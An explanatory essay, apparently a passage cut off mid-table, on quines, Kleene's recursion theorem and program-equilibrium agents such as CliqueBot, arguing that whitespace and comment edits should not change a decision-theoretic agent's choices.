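# Agents that know their own source code, and why whitespace and comments should not change their choices

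## How a program can know its own source code

Source code is the exact text of a program as people write it, including spaces and comments. Game theorists and decision theorists often model agents as programs, because a program's choices follow from its code, which others can read, copy and run in advance. Such an agent can also read its own source code while it decides, and so can reason about itself, its copies and anyone who tries to predict it.

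Some of a program's source code has no effect on what the program does. Programming languages ignore comments, which are notes for human readers, and most extra spaces and blank lines. A formatting edit changes only these parts. Few programmers would think that adding a comment creates a different program, but an agent that recognises itself by its exact text will not recognise a copy with an added comment. In some games, that is enough to make it defect instead of cooperating. How easily this happens depends partly on how the agent got its source code.

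### Two problems for programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). If both players defect, they get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

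*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) studies program games, in which the players submit computer programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other program's text and returns a move, and the players collect the payoffs for the two moves. If A and B are programs, A(B) stands for the move that A returns when given the text of B. A program that never halts needs a default move, such as defection.

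The players now choose programs instead of moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The resulting moves need not form an equilibrium of the original game, and mutual cooperation becomes possible. Oesterheld credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with first showing that such cooperation is possible. Their program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it needs its own text to compare with the other program's.

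Newcomb's problem has one player and a predictor. There are two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. Before the player chooses, the predictor puts the million in the closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player knows all this, and knows that the predictor is almost always right.

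The argument for taking both boxes is that the contents no longer depend on anything the player does, so taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. The argument for taking only the closed box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for people who take both. Philosophers have disagreed about which choice is right since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. If the player is a program, the predictor can predict its choice accurately by running a copy. The copy's text may differ from the player's own, in which case the player has to recognise that both carry out the same procedure.

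### Building a quine

It is not obvious that a program can contain its own text. Suppose a program consists of one instruction to print a string. For the program to print itself, the string would have to include the instruction, which includes the string, and so on without end.

A program can reproduce its own source code by storing a piece of text once and using it twice. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* gives an English version, which consists of the instruction "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes" followed by the same nine words in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instruction writes the nine words first without quotes and then with them, which reproduces the original text.

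Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text, without reading it from outside, a quine, after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. A two-line example in the programming language Python appears in the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes. One can build it in three steps. The starting point is a template, the text of the program with a gap where a string will go:

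```
s = ____
print(s % s)
```

Next, the programmer writes the template as a Python string. `%r` marks the gap where Python will insert a string in its quoted form, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The template becomes `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'`, which the program stores as `s`.

The last step is the substitution. In Python, `s % s` means "take the string s and fill its gap with the string s". With the stored copy in place, the program is complete:

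```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores the template. On the second line, Python replaces `%r` with the quoted template, which reproduces the first line of the file, and shortens `%%` to `%`, which reproduces the second. The output matches the file character for character.

Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, gives another method, a Lisp quine that applies a piece of code to its own text. He notes that the Python quines he found online use string substitution instead. He still argues that quines in any language are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details", based on a classification he proves for two small formal systems.

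A program that merely prints itself is of little use as an agent. But the reconstructed text is an ordinary string, and the program can do anything with it that it could do with any other string. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, makes the general point that machines can refer to themselves while they carry out other duties. A small change to the quine gives a program that measures its own length:

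```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This file has 50 characters, counting the line break between the lines, and the program prints 50. Decision theorists call it "quining" to put the trick inside a larger program. An agent could instead compare the reconstructed text with an opponent's, or search for a proof about it.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

None of this depends on a peculiarity of Python. The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* entry dates to 1938. Take any program p that expects two inputs, of which the first is the text of some program. Then there is a program q that needs only the second input, and that does with it exactly what p would do if p's first input were the text of q. In a notation close to the one Moss uses:

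⟦q⟧(r) ≃ ⟦p⟧(q, r)

Here ⟦q⟧ is the function the program q computes, r is any input, and the sign ≃ means that both sides return the same value or both run forever.

The proof in the University of Waterloo notes follows the same plan as the quine. It concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The machine q consists of three smaller machines that run one after another:

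1. The first machine writes a fixed string on the tape, in front of the input. The string is a description of the second and third machines.
2. The second machine reads that string and works out what a machine that writes it would look like. This gives a description of the first machine. It then joins the descriptions, so that the tape now holds a description of all three.
3. The third machine is p. It runs with the complete description as its first input and the original input as its second.

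In the second step, the second machine computes the description of the first from the contents of the tape. This avoids an infinite regress. If each machine instead carried a ready-made description of the other, each description would have to contain the other. In the Python quine, the stored string corresponds to the first machine, the substitution to the second, and `print` or `len` to p.

Because of the theorem, an author may write "let A be a program that refers to its own text" without arguing in a circle. Suppose we want an agent that cooperates only with programs shorter than itself. We first write a program p that takes two inputs, x and y, and cooperates if y is shorter than x and otherwise defects. This program does not refer to itself. The theorem then gives us a program A that behaves like p with A's own text as x. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides treat "compute your own description"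 as a legitimate step in describing a machine, like adding two numbers. Mathematicians who use the phrase don't need to write out the quine and seldom do.

### Being handed the text, or looking it up

A program can also be given its own text. Oesterheld assumes for convenience that every program in the game receives its own text along with its opponent's, and notes that quines can produce all the same results. Or a program can read its text from storage. According to the Python documentation, `inspect.getsource` returns the source text of an object, such as a function or module, as a single string, and raises an error if Python cannot retrieve the text.

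How an agent gets its source code hardly matters for proving theorems about program games, but it matters a good deal for reliability. An agent that receives its code as an input depends on whoever runs the game to pass the right code. An agent that reads its code from a file depends on the file being there and on nobody having edited it since the computer loaded the program. A quining agent needs no outside source for its code, but its self-knowledge is only as accurate as the copy that its author put into it.

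The three methods also respond differently to a formatting edit. If the length-measuring program receives its text as an input or reads it from a file, adding a comment makes it print a larger number, because it runs the same instructions on a longer string. With quining, the program's copy of its text includes the comment only if the author also adds it there.

### A comment, with and without an updated copy

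There are two ways to add a comment to the quine. (In Python a comment begins with `#` and runs to the end of the line.) A careful author adds it to the second line and to the stored copy as well:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)  # hi'
print(s % s)  # hi
```

This program is also a quine, and it prints the comment in both places. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture on computer security, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson shows a self-reproducing C program and points out that it can carry any amount of "excess baggage" from one copy to the next, including its own comment.

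A less careful author adds the comment to the second line and forgets the stored copy:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)  # hi
```

The program still runs without errors, but it prints the old two lines without the comment, so it is no longer a quine. It reconstructs its earlier text, not its current text. In the length-measuring program, the same error produces a wrong number. If only the second line gets a comment, the file grows from 50 characters to 56, but the program still prints 50. If the stored copy is updated too, the file has 62 characters and the program prints 62.

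Conversely, if the author puts the comment in the stored copy but not in the second line, the program prints the commented quine, which then prints itself exactly. Thompson acknowledges that his C program similarly prints a self-reproducing program rather than itself.

The careful edit is a real change to the program, not a formatting edit, because it alters the stored copy. That copy is a string the program uses, and Python does not ignore changes inside a string, even when the added characters look like a comment to a human reader. The careless edit is purely formatting, so the program does exactly what it did before, including reconstructing its old text. Anyone editing a quining agent this way must therefore either change the program or leave it with an outdated description of itself. The outdated description does no harm as long as nothing depends on the exact text. But if such an agent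 compared its reconstructed text with a perfect copy of its own file, it would conclude that the file belonged to some other program.

### Why the program cannot check

The agent cannot detect this problem from the inside. The original length-measuring program and the version with an old stored copy differ only by the comment on the second line of the latter. Python skips comments, so it carries out the same instructions on the same data in both cases. This remains true if the programmer adds any self-check to both files and their stored copies, as long as it is the same check in each. The check must therefore return the same verdict in both programs. But the reconstructed text is right in one file and wrong in the other, so one of the two verdicts is false.

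Safeguards within the program do not solve this problem. A checksum (a short number computed from a text, which usually changes if the text does) might reveal damage to the stored string, but not a comment in the source that was never copied into the string. A second stored copy can be out of date just as easily as the first.

To check that the text its quine produces matches its actual source code, the agent needs a reader outside the quine, such as a function like `getsource` or another party who holds the file and passes its text back. The agent can then compare the two strings in one line of code. But this means relying on the reader, and if the agent can do that, it could have gotten its source code that way in the first place. In a program game, the opponent is in a better position because it receives the text that the player actually submitted.

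### Text and behaviour

We can define a program's behaviour as the function it computes, that is, what it returns for each possible input. A program's text determines its behaviour, but programs with different texts can behave the same way, since adding a comment changes only the text. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves first, Kleene's theorem guarantees that any computable way of transforming programs into other programs leaves at least one program's behaviour unchanged. The transformation may still change every program's text, as it does if it adds a comment at the end.

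An agent can't always ignore texts and compare behaviours instead, because no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves exactly as the agent does. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program text, whether the program has it. Behaving exactly as a particular agent does is such a property.

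Particular cases can still be easy, and edits differ widely in how much work it takes to see that they are harmless:

| Edit | What one needs in order to see that behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|
| An extra space between symbols, or a blank line | The rules by which the language divides text into symbols |
| A new or reworded comment | The same rules, including how comments begin and end |
| A renamed variable | The grammar of the language, and which names refer to the same thing |
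| Reordered or restructured instructions | An argument about what the instructions do |
| A translation into another language | The meaning of both languages, and an argument that the two programs match |

A short routine can strip out formatting, meaning spaces, blank lines and comments, before any comparison. Rewriting a program by renaming, restructuring or translating it changes more of the text. The programmer intends to keep the behaviour the same but sometimes makes a mistake. Even renaming can change behaviour, because a new name may clash with one already in use.

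The boundary of formatting depends on the language. According to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis*, Python ignores a line that holds only spaces and perhaps a comment, but it uses the spaces at the beginning of other lines to decide which instructions belong together. Take this fragment of a player in the program game:

```
move = "cooperate"
if len(opponent) > 1000:
    note = "long program"
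    move = "defect"
```

Suppose a player written in Python defects only against programs of more than 1,000 characters. If someone deletes the four spaces before its last line, which tells it to defect, that line no longer depends on the condition above it, and the player defects against everyone. A routine that removes formatting from Python programs therefore has to keep the indentation.

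## A predictor that pays for the text itself, and the argument that formatting should not matter

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem gives up forecasting and counts characters instead. The transparent box still holds $1,000. The closed box now holds $1,000,000 if the player's source code has an even number of characters, and nothing otherwise. Call this the even-length bonus. With a Newcomb predictor who never errs, the payoffs in the two problems are:

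| | Newcomb's problem | Even-length bonus, even text | Even-length bonus, odd text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player takes only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the even-length bonus, adding one space to a program's text gains or loses it a million dollars. The space doesn't affect which boxes the program should take, because taking both pays $1,000 more whether the text's length is even or odd. In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice is the only thing about the player that affects the payoff, so two programs that differ by a space get the same money if they make the same choice.

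### Three classes of problem

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) sorts problems by which facts about the agent affect the payoff. To classify a problem, he looks at its mechanism, the procedure that determines each agent's payoff.

In an action-determined problem, the only facts about the agent that the mechanism uses are the actions the agent has already taken. In one of his examples, a brown button pays $1,000 and an orange button pays $10,000.

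In a decision-determined problem, the mechanism may also refer to what the agent is going to choose, as long as the agent faces that choice at some point. Newcomb's problem uses the player's choice twice, when the predictor fills the closed box and when the player takes the boxes. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but Newcomb's problem is decision-determined without being action-determined.

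The LessWrong post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* calls a problem algorithm-determined if the payoff depends on how the agent arrives at its choice. Yudkowsky's example is the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers an agent box A with $1,000 or box B with $2,000, and threatens to kill the agent's daughter unless the agent picks the box that comes first in the alphabet because it comes first. Taking box A to save the daughter does not work, because the superintelligence monitors the agent's reasoning as well as its choice. In a milder version, box A contains a million dollars if the predictor believes that the agent will choose alphabetically.

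The even-length bonus is the same kind of problem as the Alphabetical Box, but more extreme. Two programs that differ by a single space carry out the same algorithm, so a predictor who rewarded alphabetical choosers would treat them alike, but only one of them would get the even-length bonus.

A record of past payoffs cannot settle whether a problem is decision-determined. If every program that faced the even-length bonus happened to have an even length, all programs that made the same choice would have received the same money, and the problem would look decision-determined. This is why Yudkowsky applies his test to the mechanism. The mechanism may involve chance, so a predictor who is right 90% of the time about every agent still gives a decision-determined problem. But in a footnote to his original paper, Nozick had the predictor leave the closed box empty for anyone expected to choose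 by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky points out that this makes the payoff depend on how the agent chooses, so he drops the clause. A problem would also fail the test if its predictor forecast tidy programs well and untidy ones badly.

### The argument for invariance

For decision-determined problems, there is a short argument that a formatting edit should never change what an agent chooses:

1. In a decision-determined problem, each choice leads to a particular payoff, or to particular odds of various payoffs, and these are the same for every agent that makes the choice.
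2. A formatting edit to the agent's source code changes neither the available choices nor what they lead to.
3. So if one choice is better than all the others before the edit, the same choice is better than all the others after it.
4. An agent that chooses differently before and after the edit makes the best choice at most once.

Such an agent therefore chooses wrongly at least once. The first premise is the definition, and the second follows from it because the mechanism never uses the text. One can still dispute what "the same problem" and "better" mean.

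In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) calls two situations physically equivalent if they have the same states, actions, consequences and utilities, and epistemically equivalent if the two agents also assign the same probability to every proposition. An agent that reads its own text knows something different after the edit, so its two situations are physically but not epistemically equivalent. I don't think this justifies switching its choice. The agent has learned that its file contains an extra space, but if it knows that the problem is decision-determined, it also knows that the space doesn't affect the outcome of either choice. Switching is easier to justify if the agent is unsure what kind of problem it faces.

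"Better" here does not depend on which choice is right in Newcomb's problem. People who favour one box and people who favour two agree that adding a space to the agent's source code does not change the right choice. An agent that takes one box with one version of the text and two boxes with the other is therefore wrong in one of the two cases by either standard.

Ignoring formatting is not enough to choose well. A program that always takes both boxes ignores it and leaves with $1,000 every time. Yudkowsky describes an agent, Gloria, who does better. He stipulates that she knows what each choice leads to in any decision-determined problem, and she picks the one with the highest expected payoff. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking both boxes is worth $101,000 on average and taking only the closed box is worth $900,000. Gloria compares these averages without using her own source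 text, and takes only the closed box.

### What one added space can cost

Here is part of a program that does consult its text in Newcomb's problem:

```
if len(my_text) % 2 == 0:
    choice = "closed box only"
else:
    choice = "both boxes"
```

The first line tests whether the length is even. Assume that `my_text` holds the program's current text, read from its file. If the file has 400 characters, the program takes only the closed box. A perfect predictor predicts this, so the program gets $1,000,000. If someone then adds a space at the end of a line, the file has 401 characters and the program takes both boxes. The predictor predicts that too, so the program gets only $1,000. If the length is as likely to be odd as even, the program averages $500,500, about half of what it would get by always taking only the closed box.

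The loss shrinks as the predictor gets worse. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected payoffs in dollars are:

- closed box only: 1,000,000 × p
- both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

The difference is 2,000,000 × p − 1,001,000. At 90% accuracy, the space costs $799,000 on average, and the two choices break even at 50.05%. If the predictor merely guesses, the 400-character program makes the mistake, earning $1,000 less on average than the 401-character one.

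A program that gets its text by quining makes the same choice as before if the added space never reaches its stored copy, because it still counts its old length. If the programmer adds the space in both places, the file grows by two characters and an even length stays even. A blank line can still change the choice because it adds three characters, one in the file itself and two (`\n`) in the stored copy.

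### Ties, and copies that have to differ

The argument for invariance assumes that one choice is best. If the predictor's accuracy is exactly 50.05%, both choices are worth an average of $500,500, and an agent loses nothing by choosing based on the length of its source code. Yudkowsky treats the method of breaking ties as unimportant and has Gloria break them alphabetically.

Ties are more awkward when an agent has a copy. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory (UDT), posed a problem in which someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing otherwise.

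Without the numbers, two identical programs that don't randomise would have to make the same choice and would get nothing. They could do better by letting a comment change their choices. If only one file contained the comment `# left`, both programs could follow the rule "pick A if your text contains the comment, otherwise B" and collect $10 each.

The case does not contradict the argument, because neither A nor B is the better choice in itself. What the agent needs is a good rule for turning what it is told into a choice, and Dai's numbers serve that purpose as well as the comment does. There are four possible rules:

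| Copy 1 picks | Copy 2 picks | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Dai's original version of UDT compared individual outputs rather than whole rules. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a formal statement of it, in which the agent receives an input, works out the expected utility of each possible output and returns the best one. If copy 1 assumes that the other copy will pick whatever it picks, A and B are both worth nothing. If it assumes that the other copy will pick the opposite, A and B are both worth $10, so it might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also picks A.

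Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, chooses the whole rule before it looks at the input. In McAllister's notation, it picks the rule f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over every possible history E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how much the agent values it. Two rules tie at $10. The copies must break this tie in the same way, and they do if they use, say, the alphabet. If they let their texts decide, copy 1 might settle on "1 picks A, 2 picks B" and copy 2 on the reverse. Then both would pick A.

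Treating the comment as an input to the procedure, like one of Dai's numbers, is safer. The programmer takes `# left` out of the source code and passes the word "left" to the program separately. Both copies then run the same procedure on different inputs, and any other formatting edit is harmless. By contrast, two copies might pick A if their text has an even length and B if it has an odd length. With 200 and 201 characters, they get $10 each, but if an editor adds a space to the second file, both pick A and get nothing.

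### When the text itself is worth money

In the even-length bonus, a player whose source code has an odd number of characters cannot win the million by choosing well. But if it can edit its code before the predictor counts the characters, it should add a space.

Yudkowsky recommends the same remedy for the Alphabetical Box. The agent can rewrite itself to keep maximising expected utility except when it faces two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on a particular day. In that case, it picks the box whose label comes first alphabetically, without considering the consequences. He would think poorly of an agent that refused to make this change with its daughter's life at stake. He denies that this makes choosing alphabetically more rational in general, since the superintelligence favours one algorithm over others.

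Editing oneself has benefits and drawbacks, like any other action. In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a mother offers to pay for lunch if the agent rewrites itself to be repelled by eating animals, and the agent decides that a free lunch isn't worth it. Adding a space is a much smaller sacrifice, because it doesn't change the agent's behaviour unless its choices depend on its exact text. The agent does need to know its current length, though. A quining agent with an outdated stored copy might add a space to a file whose length was already even, and lose the million. Players in program games can likewise format their code to suit opponents that react to text.

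Yudkowsky defends his interest in decision-determined problems with a story from Derek Parfit about a man stranded in the desert. A passing driver will rescue him only if she expects him to pay her once they reach safety. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100. Even a completely selfish driver has reason to predict whether the man will pay, because her profit depends on it, and his reasoning matters to her only as evidence of what he will do.

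Yudkowsky concedes that the real-life version is not purely decision-determined, since some people may blush more readily than others depending on how they reason. Such clues can be misleading, and a predictor who reads programs might similarly misjudge one with a strange layout. An agent that expects to meet such a predictor has a reason to keep its code tidy, but no reason to let the layout affect its choice.

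### Every procedure loses somewhere

Losing money in Newcomb's problem may seem like weak evidence against an agent sensitive to formatting, because one can always invent a problem in which a given agent does badly. A commenter called KnaveOfAllTrades raised this objection under the LessWrong post *Identity and quining in UDT*. For any algorithm, we can imagine a world where a proton beam destroys every computer that starts to run it. The algorithm does terribly there, but that doesn't make it a bad algorithm.

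The post's author replied that the proton beam problem is not decision-determined, because the outcome depends directly on the agent's algorithm and not only on its decisions. No theory can do best on every problem, but one might do best on a reasonable class of problems, and theories should be compared on that class.

Skalse shows that no decision theory can meet even this standard. Let XDT be any decision theory. A player may take one of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise contains $2,000. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. Either way, a theory that recommends the other box earns its followers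 $1,000 more. Yet the person who fills the boxes doesn't need to know which theory the player follows, and all players who take the same box get the same amount.

This does not conflict with Yudkowsky's claim that no agent systematically outperforms Gloria on decision-determined problems, because Gloria is supposed to know what each choice leads to, and she cannot know this when XDT is her own procedure. If she knew that the opaque box was full, she would take it, and it would then be empty. If she knew that it was empty, she would take the transparent box, and the opaque one would then be full.

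Randomising helps in some problems of this kind. *Identity and quining in UDT* considers a predictor who simulates XDT and penalises the player for making the same choice. If XDT picks each option with equal probability, no other theory can do better. Randomising does not help against Skalse's boxes. If XDT takes each box half the time, it permits taking the opaque box, so that box is empty. Its followers average $500, while a player who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

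Skalse considers whether followers of different theories face the same problem here, given that they expect different things to be in the box. If they don't, XDT has not done worse than another theory on the same problem. But then a one-boxer and a two-boxer who can each predict their own choice don't face the same Newcomb's problem either, and many people would be reluctant to give up comparing them.

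The argument for invariance only compares an agent with a reformatted copy of itself in front of the same boxes, so it doesn't require a theory that always wins. Suppose XDT takes the transparent box, and an added space makes a copy of it take the opaque one. If the person filling the boxes consulted the original, the copy leaves with $2,000 and the original with $1,000. The original chose wrongly, so the argument holds. But a version of XDT that ignored the space would have made the same mistake with both texts, so in this problem sensitivity to formatting earns the copy an extra $1,000. That gain is luck, because if the person had consulted the copy instead, the opaque box would have been empty and the added space would have cost the copy $1,000.

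## A program that cooperates only with its exact copy

A predictor that counts characters is an artificial case, but players in a program game have a practical reason to care about exact text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates only when its opponent's text matches its own cannot be exploited. Researchers came up with such a program three times in twenty years.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) begins with Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. To avoid questions about free will and backwards causation, Howard replaced the players with programs that read each other before they move. He took this idea from the economist Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads.

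A program could simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes. Howard's program, MIRROR, only checks whether its opponent is identical to itself. It cooperates if so and otherwise defects. In a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, where each program plays every other program once, each defector scores 9 points and each MIRROR scores 13.

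Howard first wrote the self-check in English. The instructions end with a quotation of themselves, and whoever follows them checks that the opponent's text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. An appendix gives a version in the programming language BASIC. Just before the paper went to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently found the result in an unpublished article of 1984.

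*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" and started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz's program, written in a small language he devised, tests whether `P1 = P2`, where `P1` and `P2` are the two players' texts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a clique of identical programs.

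Here is a Python version that gets its own text by quining:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nmove = "cooperate" if opponent == me else "defect"'
me = s % s
move = "cooperate" if opponent == me else "defect"
```

The first two lines reconstruct the whole program and store it as `me`. The game supplies the other player's text as `opponent`, and the last line compares the two.

### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

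If both players submit this program, A, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits A and the other submits any other text, A defects, so the other player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching from A, so two copies of A form a program equilibrium.

A only compares the other program's text with its own, so it doesn't matter how clever the other program is or whether it randomises. A always finishes, because comparing two finite texts takes a finite number of steps. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect while the program cooperates. A is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its exact copy, which cooperates back.

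Tennenholtz extends the method to other games. The players agree on what each will do, possibly at random, and all submit one program that carries out the agreement if the texts match. If one text differs, the other players' programs punish its owner. This gives an equilibrium whenever the agreement gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee while being punished. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that amount is 1, because a player can always defect. Two players could therefore submit a program that cooperates half the time, which gives each an average of 1.5.

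In all these equilibria, an extra space in a player's text counts as a breach of the agreement.

### What one comment costs

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) calls the program IsMeBot and points out that small changes break the cooperation. The original defects against a copy with an added comment, and versions in C++ and Python defect against each other. Howard had noticed the problem in 1988. Inserting extra spaces in a line of his program, and in its stored copy of that line, creates a new type that cooperates with its own copies but not with the old type. He remarked that such divisions also occur in the real world.

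The edit can be unintentional. Windows programs traditionally mark the end of a line with two characters and Linux programs with one, so software that converts a file from one system to the other changes the text at every line break.

Suppose that everyone in a large population submits a CliqueBot, but in k different formats, all equally common. A random opponent has the same format with probability 1/k, in which case both players get 2. Otherwise both get 1. The expected payoff per game is

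2 × 1/k + 1 × (1 − 1/k) = 1 + 1/k

| Number of formats (k) | Chance of a match | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 |

Programs that always defect would get 1, so with ten formats CliqueBots lose nine tenths of the benefit of cooperating. Each independent yes-or-no choice about spacing doubles the number of formats, so ten choices give 1,024 formats and an expected payoff of about 1.001.

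A player whose format is used by a share p of the population earns 1 + p on average. With shares of 90% and 10%, players of the common format average 1.9 and players of the rare one 1.1, so an author does best to copy the most popular text exactly. Two players with different formats are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by adopting the other's text. But if both switch at once, their texts still don't match.

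*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls cooperation between exact copies "fairly trivial" and cites an earlier judgement that it is too fragile for practical use. That judgement seems right for programs that people write separately. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of someone in a different community who writes a slightly different CliqueBot. But if both players download the same file and don't edit it, comparing texts is quick and safe.

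### The original and two edited copies

So far, each edited program has known its own new text, which a quining program does only if its author also updates the stored copy. The careful author changes both:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nmove = "cooperate" if opponent == me else "defect"  # hi'
me = s % s
move = "cooperate" if opponent == me else "defect"  # hi
```

The careless author adds the comment only to the last line:

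```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nmove = "cooperate" if opponent == me else "defect"'
me = s % s
move = "cooperate" if opponent == me else "defect"  # hi
```

Call these programs Updated and Outdated. Updated cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Outdated still reconstructs the text of A, so it cooperates only with A. Each cell below lists the left-hand program's payoff first.

| | A | Updated | Outdated |
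|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Updated** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Outdated** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

When A meets Outdated, A defects because of the comment in Outdated's text. Outdated cooperates because A's text matches its stored copy, so it gets 0. Outdated also defects against its own copies, because their texts contain a comment that its stored copy lacks. In a population that is half A and half Outdated, A averages 2.5 and Outdated 0.5.

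Yet Python ignores the comment, so A and Outdated return the same move for every opponent's text. Of the two, only A is unexploitable, so when opponents can read a program's text, its behaviour alone doesn't determine whether they can exploit it. The argument that a formatting edit shouldn't matter applied to decision-determined problems, and a game against A is not one, because A's move depends on the text it reads.

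The economist Mikio Nakayama finds the same pattern of payoffs in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. He calls a program in Outdated's position altruistic because it sacrifices itself for a program that gives nothing back. He also shows that if programs multiply according to their payoffs, a population of A resists invaders, while the altruists die out.

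### What counts as a minor change

Vladimir Slepnev, who worked on programs that cooperate on the basis of proofs, ran into a related puzzle when he tried to say precisely that such programs tolerate minor changes and CliqueBot does not. CliqueBot is just as tolerant if a change counts as minor whenever the program still makes the same move against every opponent. Outdated makes the same moves as A, including cooperating with A, so the change from A to Outdated is minor and has not affected the program's cooperation.

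The definition covers the moves a program makes but leaves out the moves others make in response to its text. As the table shows, those responses are why Outdated loses its 2 points.

One way to define tolerance of minor changes is to list the permitted edits, such as changes to comments and spacing, and check whether the original and edited programs still cooperate with each other. CliqueBot fails this test whether or not the author updates the stored copy. Requiring every opponent to treat the two versions alike would be less useful, because no change would then count as minor. For any two different texts, some opponent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

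A similar question came up before a 2013 tournament for programs that read each other's source code. The rules did not let programs open files, so a program that needed its own text had to use a quine. Some participants suggested that the organiser give each program its text. Another objected that this would spoil a useful test of whether an opponent relies on exact text. The test runs two disguised copies of the opponent, with different texts but the same behaviour, against each other. If they defect, the opponent probably recognises itself by its text. The objector worried that programs given their true texts would detect the disguise.

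In reply, a participant proposed a wrapper. The original was in Scheme, but in Python it looks like this:

```
def clique(me, opponent):
    return "cooperate" if opponent == me else "defect"

def wrapped_clique(me, opponent):
    return clique(CLIQUE_TEXT, opponent)
```

`CLIQUE_TEXT` stands for the text of the unwrapped program. WrappedCliqueBot ignores the source text the game gives it as its own and passes `CLIQUE_TEXT` to the program inside. The inner program receives exactly the inputs it would receive without the wrapper, so no extra check in its code could detect the wrapper.

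The wrapper's author then noticed that an outsider can tell the two programs apart by giving both a false text as `me`. This changes what CliqueBot does but not what WrappedCliqueBot does. But a quining program also ignores that input, and the author thought it might be unfair to penalise a program for that.

In an actual game, WrappedCliqueBot is in the same position as Outdated. It cooperates with CliqueBot, but CliqueBot defects because WrappedCliqueBot's source code is longer than its own. Two WrappedCliqueBots defect against each other.

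### Comparing simplified texts

A program can tolerate some edits if it simplifies both texts before comparing them. Let N be a routine that does this. The program cooperates if N(opponent) = N(me) and otherwise defects. Two copies are in equilibrium as long as N always finishes and never gives the same result for programs that behave differently. If a player switches to a program for which N gives a different result, the player gets at most 1. If N gives the same result, the replacement behaves like the original and the player still gets 2.

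The main options, from the simplest to the most elaborate, are:

| What the program compares | Edits it catches | Edits it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text without formatting | Comments, blank lines, extra spaces | Unnecessary brackets |
| Syntax trees | The above, and unnecessary brackets | Renamed variables |
| Syntax trees with standard names | The above, and most renamed variables | Reordered instructions |
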